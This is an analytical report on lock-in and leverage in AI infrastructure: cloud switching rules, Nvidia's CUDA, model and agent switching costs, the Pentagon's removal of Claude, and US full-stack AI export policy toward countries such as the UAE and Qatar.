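The law can require a provider to hand over data in a usable format, but it can't make two databases work the same way. AWS has published the export formats for more than 200 of its services, which helps engineers plan a move, but they still have to rewrite the software. Providers that rent out basic machines have to help customers reach equivalent performance elsewhere. More elaborate services, such as databases, take the most work to replace, but their providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and exportable data.

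The European Commission is also considering stricter rules for the two largest providers. On November 18, 2025, it opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. In two of them, it is assessing whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers even though they fall short of the Act's numerical thresholds, according to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). In the third, it is examining whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services. That investigation covers compatibility between clouds, access to data, product bundling and one-sided contracts, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*.

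The European Commission reached a preliminary view on June 25, 2026, that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should both count as gatekeepers. It cited high switching costs and lock-in, and said the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Eleven months earlier, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had found that AI played a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow.

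Amazon responded that the extra rules could hurt Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models, Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. AWS has about 30% of the European cloud market and Azure 25%.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced whether it would designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers, but people familiar with the matter expected a decision within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. If designated, the companies would have six months to make their services compatible with others and let customers take their data elsewhere. They could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. They may also have to meet unspecified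 new conditions, according to UA.News' *EU may designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*.

### What easier switching does to leverage

If AWS's service is just as good, Microsoft could make the company in the example accept any condition that costs the company less than $1,434,000. Without egress fees, the limit would be $1,377,000, so the company would accept nearly all the same conditions. Cheaper rewriting or portable licenses would lower the limit much more.

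Cheap transfers and direct connections between clouds weaken the threat of a sudden cut-off far more than a free exit does, because they make it less expensive to keep an up-to-date copy of a customer's systems on a second cloud. Suppose the company would lose $20,000 for each day offline and needs 180 days to move. If Microsoft cut it off without notice, the time offline alone would cost $3.6 million. If it had a tested copy of its systems on AWS that could take over in two days, it would lose $40,000. The Data Act's switching timetable offers less protection against a cut-off, because it starts when a customer asks to leave, and a customer that has just lost its service needs a replacement the same day.

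These rules reduce the power of individual companies more than that of the US government. Under the British commitments, AWS and Microsoft will first connect to each other and to Google, and consider other clouds later, so the easiest moves will be between three American companies bound by the same laws and sanctions. British or European customers could escape those laws and sanctions only by moving to a provider outside American control, which is part of the appeal of European plans for home-grown clouds. The CMA left questions of technological independence to the British government.

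Easier switching would also weaken a European regulator that relied on one cloud company's terms of service to oversee AI developers. The regulator would need a legal duty that covers every cloud company serving European customers.

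## What it costs to change AI software or models

Engineers' time was the largest cost of moving from Azure to Amazon. Changing AI chips or models takes the same kind of work, because programmers write code for one company's chips and businesses build products around one developer's models. Redirecting requests to a different model can take an afternoon, while moving a model to a new kind of chip used to take up to a year. AI coding agents now do much of this work, so older estimates of the cost are often too high.

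### Why programs written for Nvidia's chips are hard to move

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could run ordinary calculations on chips designed for graphics. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Ian Buck, the Nvidia executive who largely built it, says his team changed the C programming language as little as possible. A programmer could keep most of a program as it was and mark the part, called a kernel, that should run on thousands of processor cores at once. CUDA now also includes debugging tools and more than 1,000 libraries, many of them collections of ready-made kernels for common tasks.

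Most AI developers rarely write kernels. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, which calls CUDA's kernels when the model runs on Nvidia chips. To move the model to another chip, they need a version of PyTorch that calls that chip's kernels. Google now offers one for its AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has announced one for its Trainium chips. Google's version requires only small changes to a program, according to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?*, but the program may run more slowly because PyTorch works best with Nvidia hardware.

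Developers of the largest models write many of their own kernels to gain speed, and they have to rewrite these. The number depends on whether the chips will serve users or train models. To serve users, a chip has to process the prompt and then produce the reply token by token. To train a model, it also has to calculate corrections to the model's weights and exchange them with thousands of other chips.

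Code translated for a new chip can be correct but still run slowly. Chips differ in how much fast memory they have and how they move data, so engineers have to retune each kernel. This tuning is difficult for AI models even on Nvidia's own hardware. *CUDABench* (2026) tested leading models on writing CUDA kernels and found that code from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash reached only about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak speed.

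Errors are harder to notice than slowness, because a faulty kernel can produce plausible but wrong numbers. Someone has to check each version for correctness and speed on different amounts of data, according to Utro.ru's *ИИ-агенты начали ослаблять программный барьер Nvidia вокруг платформы CUDA* (2026). *Kaizen* (2026) reports that moving large scientific programs off CUDA by hand can take months. The best of a set of AI models trained for this work translated CUDA code correctly 79% of the time.

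Nvidia's chips have a network effect because other programmers have written software for CUDA. Nvidia tells investors that its growing base of developers and installed chips "increases the value of our platform for our customers". In 2024 it counted more than 300 libraries and five million developers, according to Mint's *Why Nvidia is still the undisputed king of AI*, and by 2026 it had about six million developers. Old CUDA code still runs on new Nvidia chips, so customers keep accumulating software even as their chips wear out.

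Coding agents weaken this network effect, because a developer who can have a missing library written in days depends less on other people's work. But Buck argues that agents are speeding up CUDA's adoption, since programmers also use them to write CUDA code. Both can be true, because if agents make every platform easier to program, Nvidia keeps its lead in tested software but that lead saves customers less labor.

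### Developers that already use other chips

Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In November 2026 it told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done the software work for AMD's MI355X chip in about three days, writing or converting almost all the kernels. Similar jobs had taken dozens of engineers six to 12 months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* notes that the three days covered only prompt processing for one model. Anthropic did not say how long the rest took or how the speed compared with Nvidia's chips. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time, and both AMD and Nvidia had agreed to buy some.

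The result is still a large advance. In August 2025 AMD's researchers tested an AI agent against 30 expert-written kernels. It got 19 right, and on average they ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. By July 2026 OpenAI engineer Philippe Tillet said that one person had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's newest systems. Meta uses Google's TPUs in production.

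Whether moving is worthwhile depends largely on how much a developer spends on chips. Suppose a rival's chips have the same theoretical speed as Nvidia's and cost 30% less. If the move took 30 engineers at $15,000 a month each, it would cost $2.7 million over six months or $5.4 million over a year. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips would save $3 million a year and recover the cost in 11 to 22 months. A company that spends $1 billion a year would recover it within a week. One that spends $1 million a year would need nine to 18 years, by which time it would have replaced the chips several times.

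If AI cut the porting cost to almost nothing, the small company could move too, but only if its programs ran well enough on the rival's chips. If they ran at just 70% of their speed on Nvidia's chips, the company would need 1.43 times as many chips and would save nothing. It would have to test the programs on the rival's hardware to learn how fast they ran. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has reported that AMD itself lacked enough GPUs for its coding agents to test on.

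Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". That is too dismissive given what OpenAI and Meta are doing, but these companies are among the world's largest chip buyers and can afford specialists. ServerNews observes that Chinese companies must either adapt their chips to CUDA or abandon Nvidia's software, so their moves to domestic chips, such as Huawei's, are weak evidence of whether a customer with a choice would leave.

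Nvidia has kept these customers so far, but they no longer use its chips exclusively. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's contracts now make switching harder than its code does. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", so it would still owe the money even if it rewrote its software in three days.

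Easier porting also limits the conditions Nvidia can impose on its customers. A cloud company that accepts Nvidia's limit on Chinese business does so because it wants Nvidia's next chips. If its own customers could use AMD's chips just as easily, it could refuse the limit, though it would still have to obey American export rules.

### What usage data show about loyalty to a model

Many model suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI popularized. Programmers can often try another supplier's model by changing only the address, the key and the model name. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, makes this even easier by offering hundreds of them through one API, and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy.

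In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's public data on daily usage of 249 models between January and April 2025 to study how customers responded to new models, focusing on three releases. Customers adopted each new model quickly, and its usage settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but there was no obvious drop in use of rival models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without visibly taking customers from other models.

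Fradkin was puzzled that Anthropic kept its customers when switching seemed easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, against Gemini's 72.9%. Customers may have valued qualities that the benchmark missed, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude. Only the last is a switching cost. A customer who stays because the product is better will accept more demands from the supplier, but only until a rival improves.

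In a larger study that followed the market through the end of 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point that year. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50% early in the year before Google overtook it. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equally large suppliers to about five.

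These figures probably overstate how readily most businesses switch, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups that have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Even these customers do not always choose the cheapest option. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 10% gained only about 11% more usage. That is a weak response for identical models, although hosts differ in speed and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices.

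To study larger companies, Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's cloud covering July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% to just over 50%. But most companies with several models sent more than 90% of their requests to one of them, which suggests they were trying out the others. These figures are based on models rather than developers, so a company that used two OpenAI models counted as having several, and OpenAI made most of the popular models on Microsoft's cloud at the time. The records also cover only Microsoft's cloud, so a company that used one OpenAI model there and Claude through Amazon appeared to have only one model.

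### Shares, switching and multi-homing

A supplier can lose market share without losing any customers, so a change in share does not prove that customers are switching. Suppose businesses spend $100 million on models and OpenAI receives $50 million. If total spending triples and OpenAI receives $81 million, its share falls from 50% to 27% while its revenue grows by 62%.

OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, according to survey figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Yet only 11% of business teams said they had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Executives reported these figures themselves, so they are weaker evidence than payment records.

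| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | OpenAI fell from 50% to 27% in two years | Whether any customer left |
| Switching rate | 11% of business teams changed provider in a year | How many moved only part of their work |
| Cancellations | About 4% of business customers a month | Whether they went to a rival or gave up AI |
| Multi-homing | 52% of businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both | Whether either supplier could take over all the work |

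The last two rows come from Ramp, the payments company. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports almost identical cancellation rates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that businesses were adding Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. At a cancellation rate of 4% a month, though, a supplier would lose 39% of its customers within a year. By contrast, the British regulator found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers a year moved between Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ramp's cancellations include businesses that gave up on AI altogether, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

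Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. This seems to contradict the finding that businesses were only adding suppliers. Both can be right if many of these customers moved their main work but kept paying the old vendor, or if switching became more common between the two reports.

For plain model access, the evidence is mostly against the claim that the first supplier keeps its customers. OpenAI had the early lead, but Anthropic passed it in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. OpenAI has since recovered some ground. Half of the businesses that pay for AI now pay both companies, so either one would struggle to impose an unwelcome condition on them.

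### What stays behind when the address changes

Companies adjust their prompts to a particular model by trial and error, and have to test them again on a new one. They often have to do this even if they stay with the same supplier, because they move to its newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A business that already retests its prompts twice a year can include a rival's model at little extra cost.

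Switching suppliers during a long conversation also has a one-time cost, because the customer loses the old supplier's cache, a temporary, processed copy of recent text that suppliers charge much less to reread. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by sending the same text to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that didn't. At 200,000 tokens, the request to Qwen cost about 26 times as much. Qwen's price for uncached text was 44% lower than DeepSeek's, so the extra cost came entirely from losing the cache. If a cached request costs a tenth of a cent, moving 10,000 such conversations costs about $260, once.

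Fine-tuned models are harder to move to another supplier. To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer provides examples and the supplier trains a customized version, which usually stays on the supplier's servers. The customer can take its examples elsewhere but has to pay for new training and test the result.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also build up memory. They may store whole conversations or notes that a model has condensed from them. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when a new model inherits this memory in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and had two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, read each other's memory.

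Facts in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", transferred almost perfectly between models. Free-form notes transferred less predictably. Compared with notes the new model had written itself, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when one model took over from the other and fell by 13.3 points in the opposite direction. Most of the accuracy lost with notes was lost when a model first wrote them, because it left out facts. Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes, with a target of 90% recovery. They missed it in all 48 cases without the original conversations, but with them they reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

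The test used one pair of small models and artificial data, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models. But even a better model probably could not recover a fact that nobody kept. A business that keeps its own records of what its agents did can rebuild their memory with any supplier. If the only record is on a supplier's platform, the business depends on that supplier to hand it over. Individuals may face a similar problem with a personal assistant. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving one after years of private conversations is difficult psychologically as well as practically.

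Agents also depend on the software that connects them to tools and controls what they remember. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) explains that each team usually builds these functions into its own application, so moving to another platform means rewriting them or translating files and prompts. Careful design can avoid much of this work. *GENESIS* (2026) describes a set of agents for mobile network research whose instructions are ordinary text files that call separate scripts, so the team can change platforms just by connecting the new one to the same files.

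### A chat feature and a company-wide agent system

A retailer might pay $10,000 a month for a hosted model that answers questions about deliveries in a chat feature on its website. An engineer could connect the feature to another supplier in a day and then spend two weeks testing and adjusting the prompts.

A larger company pays $100,000 a month for 40 agents that answer email, update sales records and write code. The agents use 24 internal tools, a memory store and one fine-tuned model, and run on the supplier's platform. Suppose each agent takes two weeks to rewrite and test, and each tool takes a week to reconnect. The move takes three months, during which the company pays both suppliers. Its bulk contract with the old supplier then runs for another three months. The table uses the earlier figure of $15,000 a month for an engineer or security reviewer.

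| Cost | Chat feature | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the new supplier | $750 | Included below |
| Rewriting and testing prompts or agents | $7,500 | $300,000 |
| Reconnecting tools | None | $90,000 |
| Moving memory and repeating the fine-tuning | None | $60,000 |
| Security approval | None | $90,000 |
| Paying both suppliers during the move | None | $300,000 |
| Unused part of the bulk contract | None | $300,000 |
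| Total | $8,250 | $1,140,000 |
| Total in months of the old supplier's bill | 0.8 | 11.4 |

The retailer would reject almost any condition that costs it more than $8,250, while the larger company would put up with demands costing over a million dollars. A sudden cut-off widens the gap. The retailer might lose a day of service. If the larger company lost $20,000 a day during its 90-day move, it would lose $1.8 million on top of $540,000 for engineers and reviewers, even if it no longer owed the old supplier anything.

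As with a change of cloud, AI agents could do much of the engineering. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in "evaporates" wherever it consisted only of the work of migrating. If agents did 90% of the engineers' work here, the total would fall only to $735,000, mostly because the company would still be paying two suppliers and waiting for approval. Customers can reduce the remaining cost by negotiating shorter contracts and getting a second supplier approved in advance.

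### How firmly agents hold a customer

Investment analysts expect customers to stay with the AI agents they adopt. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as so deeply embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance systems that a change of model would not dislodge it. The report offers little evidence of what customers do when they have a reason to leave. Microsoft canceled most Claude Code licenses in one of its divisions by June 30, 2026, according to reporting by The Verge cited in Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*. But Microsoft sells its own coding agent, so its decision may not be typical.

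The Pentagon is a better test because it had to replace Claude in systems that depended on it. In March 2026, after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, it ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. The order allowed exceptions only for critical work with no viable alternative. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Anthropic was then the only developer with models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

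Military users expected replacing Claude to be difficult. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed switching, hoping the dispute would end, and others who went back to searching large datasets in Excel. Palantir's targeting and intelligence system, Maven, used prompts and workflows that programmers had built with Claude Code. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

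The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Anthropic's products. It missed its target of the end of August because Claude was part of so many systems. In September it was preparing to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On October 5 the BBC reported that the military had stopped using Anthropic's products, as iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) recounts. By then Google, OpenAI and xAI had expanded their work with the military.

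The Pentagon could order its staff to accept the disruption, and it has not published what the move cost or whether the replacements work as well. Few companies would accept such disruption without a strong reason, so an agent supplier can probably keep most customers through ordinary price increases and minor new conditions. But even a customer with classified systems and no approved substitute left in seven months, so a supplier has the most leverage over such a customer if it can cut off service at once. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude in March, during the war with Iran, the military would have lost the only model approved for its classified networks.

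## Exporting the whole stack to create dependence

The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. Since July 2025 the US government has been trying to make it similarly hard for other countries to stop using American AI. It encourages companies to sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad as one package, hoping that whoever builds on American technology will keep using it. How hard it is to switch depends on which layers a country buys and whether it owns or rents them.

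### Control, diffusion and leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sorts the American debate into three strategies, drawing on dozens of interviews, including some in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Bangalore. One strategy, control, would keep the best chips and models within a small club of close allies. Its supporters expect AI to change the balance of power within years. They fear that a host government could steal model weights from a data center on its soil, or seize the building as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

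Under a diffusion strategy, the United States would sell its technology widely and quickly. Supporters tend to think that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that export controls mostly help foreign rivals win markets. American controls on commercial satellites, for example, may have helped other countries' space industries grow. Supporters also want American companies to be first in markets such as cloud computing, where switching costs and network effects favor companies that are already established.

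A leverage strategy would trade access for concessions, one country at a time. Some supporters would ask only for AI safeguards, such as know-your-customer checks in new data centers. Others would ask a country to drop Huawei equipment or back American positions at the United Nations. Winter-Levy warns that negotiators who underestimate how much the other side needs the technology will settle for too little, and that those who overestimate it will lose the deal to China.

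Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained about its long wait for licenses to equip a partnership with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The wait continued even after G42 had reportedly given up its investments in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei technology.

Promoting exports of the full stack is mainly a way to spread the technology, with leverage as a later benefit. A buyer will accept conditions to get something it doesn't have, but after delivery the seller can rely only on what the buyer would lose by leaving.

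### From the Action Plan to 33 packages

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to carry this out, and Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program that October. According to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026), delays and some confusion followed, and companies could not apply until April 2026.

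Each group of applicants had to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that the rules presumed a package was American enough if US content made up at least 51% of the hardware's value. Foreign companies could join unless they were based in China or under Chinese control. Applicants had to name a target market and their foreign competitors there. They had a better chance if American involvement could sway a buyer who was also considering Chinese technology.

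On November 16, 2026, Commerce selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, from 78 applications. Selection brings government support but no export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the White House now requires the government to use for AI.

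On November 30 the program opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering the whole stack. This will probably attract more sellers, but it drops the bundling that was meant to lead buyers of one American layer to buy the others. The program may also reward sales that would have happened anyway. CNAS (2025) advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, similarly argue against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless.

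The largest commitments so far came from talks between governments. In 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). On November 23, 2026, Washington agreed to authorize up to 300,000 for Qatar through 2028. A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. These figures are ceilings and plans, and give little indication of how many chips have arrived.

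### The case for arriving first

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win, Part I* argued in 2025 that some layers of the stack, such as AI data centers and government software, are durable because customers rarely replace them and pay a lot when they do. The first company to sell a government such a system may fill that need for years, and can then sell other products on top of it.

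The think tank's main comparison is with Huawei's 5G telephone equipment. Britain banned the equipment in 2020, and the think tank puts the cost of removing it at $650 million over seven years. If rival equipment was just as good, Huawei could in theory have demanded concessions worth up to that sum. But Britain paid to switch, so costs of this size won't stop a government from switching if it sees a security risk in staying.

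The foundation also argues that time is short, because China will probably one day make enough AI chips to export. Supporters in the administration share this worry. David Sacks warned that China was already offering poorer countries Huawei chips with DeepSeek models. Nvidia argues that access to its chips keeps the world's developers on American technology.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) replies that Huawei had no chips to spare. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few for China's own needs, and its published plans included no chip matching Nvidia's H200 before late 2027. This shortage weakens the case for hurrying to sell chips for training. It matters less for running finished models, which can take fewer top-end chips, so China may be able to offer other countries local data centers sooner than Huawei's plans suggest.

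Another problem with the comparison to 5G is that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software with it, whereas an Nvidia chip will run almost any developer's model.

### Can chip sales keep China dependent?

The same argument has shaped policy on selling chips to China, where some officials hoped to keep developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese developers do depend on American hardware, which they used to train 100 of 103 models they created in 2024, according to AI Frontiers. The count may come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a policy report that the article cites for the chart beside it. The count includes small and huge models equally, and doesn't separate chips that the developers bought legally from chips they smuggled or rented abroad.

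Dependence on American chips has not extended to American models. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open-weight models in September 2025, and many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips. AI Frontiers adds that each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for American developers, who have faced shortages.

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, which its owner can later replace with another brand. Chinese developers are already preparing to switch. DeepSeek trains on American chips but is adapting its models to run on Chinese ones. Beijing also discourages the use of some American chips through energy rules and security warnings.

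Just Security also cites Anthropic and Google, which moved much of their work away from Nvidia. These examples are weaker evidence about China, because both companies moved to chips designed by Google or Amazon, which are also American. A Chinese developer that wants to leave American technology altogether gives up more than Anthropic did, because it has to use Huawei's slower, scarcer chips.

As long as Huawei sells all the chips it can make, Nvidia's sales in China mostly add to the country's total computing power. Some supporters of these sales hope that each one takes a customer from Huawei and so slows its growth, but that works only if Huawei has chips left over. Beijing can also keep funding domestic chips whatever Nvidia sells.

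### What leaving each layer would take

A country might buy chips for a state-owned data center, rent an American cloud for its ministries, and use American models and applications on both.

| What the country has | What it must do to leave | What the supplier can still demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Buy another maker's chips as the old ones wear out, and adapt its software | Conditions on the next shipment |
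| Cloud services it rents | Copy out its data, rewrite its software and find enough computing power elsewhere | New conditions at any time, backed by the threat of a cut-off |
| Hosted models | Redirect its requests and retest them, or rebuild its agents | Little for simple uses, much more where agents do daily work |
| Applications that hold its records | Move the records, retrain staff and replace connected software | Higher prices or new terms at each renewal |

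Suppose the country owns 100,000 chips of mixed ages and each lasts four years. If American sales stopped, it would lose about 25,000 chips a year and still have half after two years. But an American cloud company could cut off its ministries the same day. In the earlier examples, changing clouds cost a company about 14 months of its normal bill, replacing a system of 40 agents cost about 11 months, and replacing a simple chat feature cost less than one month.

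Those examples involved switching between suppliers that were often both American. A country that wants to escape Washington's reach has to give up all American suppliers. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) points out that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals as Nvidia's. If the country's software ran perfectly on AMD's chips, Nvidia would have less power over the country, but the US government would have just as much. Washington's power over chip buyers therefore depends far more on non-American chips being worse or unavailable than on CUDA.

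Selling one layer of the stack can also make a country less dependent on another. A country that only rents hosted models from American companies needs both a new model and somewhere to run it if it wants to replace them. Once it owns 100,000 American chips, it can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it at home. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order behind the exports program, acknowledged in November 2025 that the United States might subsidize data centers abroad that end up running Chinese models.

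Ball's remedy is for American developers to build the data centers with hardware companies and run the AI services themselves, as OpenAI aims to do in its "OpenAI for Countries" program. Under such a contract, an American company would operate both the chips and the model, so the country could come to depend on it for both.

A buyer of a complete package may still find the model easy to replace. Salesforce's package runs AI agents on both Salesforce's models and other companies' models, so a buyer could change the model and keep the rest. A buyer that stays with Salesforce will probably do so because its records and daily work are in Salesforce's software.

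### The conditions on chips for the UAE

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on July 10, 2026, lets American companies ship advanced chips without a license to Emirati government agencies, G42, G42's cloud division Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Shipments to anyone else in the country still need a license.

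The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the approved list. G42 can't legally pass its chips to an unapproved company without a license, and the export bureau keeps an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch such transfers. But, as with other chip sales, the bureau can punish only the transfers it finds. The condition also may not cover G42's cloud customers, since the bureau has long advised that renting computing power doesn't count as receiving the chip.

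A second condition does cover renting. Approval doesn't exempt G42 from Commerce's general rules on forbidden uses, so it would need a license for rentals to Chinese companies above the November rule's threshold. For chips already in Abu Dhabi, the bureau would again have to rely mainly on withholding later shipments. It could also downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion. The UAE could then lose more than chips, because its new status also makes it easier to import military goods, satellites and oil equipment.

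The UAE also promised to match its own data center projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Washington can hold up later approvals if the UAE doesn't invest. The July rule doesn't restrict which models G42 runs, so G42 could fill its data centers with Chinese models.

G42 and Core42 have approval only until April 6, 2027. To keep it after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask the bureau to renew it. The bureau hasn't said what becoming a U.S. company means, but it could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting sensitive operations under a separate American board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

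This deadline gives Washington strong leverage for now, because the UAE's plans require far more chips than it was first allowed to buy. At the earlier estimate of 758 H100s per megawatt, the 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would draw about 46 megawatts, less than 1% of the planned campus's power. Even if newer chips draw twice as much, the share is under 2%. But the deadline also gives G42 a reason to buy as many chips as it can before April. Chips delivered in early 2027 should last until at least 2030, and Washington would have little to withhold from G42 once its buildings were full.

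Washington has more control over the chips that American companies run in the Gulf. If Microsoft operates a data center in Abu Dhabi, the US government can order Microsoft to cut off a customer there, long after the chips arrive. Two-thirds of the chips promised to Qatar are for data centers of this kind, and the other third is for QAI, the state's own AI company. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the agreement contains rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers, which the export bureau will monitor. The announcement doesn't give the terms of these rules or the penalties for breaking them.

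An American company that runs a data center abroad still depends on conditions in the host country. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it couldn't restore data that customers had stored in only one of its zones there.

If G42 became an American company, Washington could give it orders directly, as it did with Anthropic in June. Becoming American would also damage G42's business, because the company sells "sovereign AI", computing power that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use without putting their data under a foreign country's laws. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch".

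The UAE has ways to resist. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its funds own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, an investor in G42, also wants the chip shipments to continue. Cutting off G42 would put some of this at risk, so the threat is less credible than the rule's text suggests. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's approval without restructuring the company. Park thinks the rule will stay vague "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

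## How using the leverage weakens it

When a government cuts off one customer, the others learn they could be next, and some start paying for alternatives. Customers with alternatives lose less if they are cut off, so they will accept fewer conditions. Political scientists and economists had already described this feedback in trade and banking. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models was the first big test of it in AI. In Europe, the shutdown has so far changed what officials say much more than what businesses buy.

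### Trading partners and hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) studied how a country gains power over its trading partners, with Nazi Germany as the main example. Germany bought so much from some smaller countries that they couldn't easily have replaced it as a customer. Hirschman thought a small country's obvious defense was to keep any one great power from accounting for too much of its trade. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he added a reason to expect dependent countries to escape. The relationship matters far more to the dependent country than to the dominant one, so it works harder to get out than the dominant country works to keep it in.

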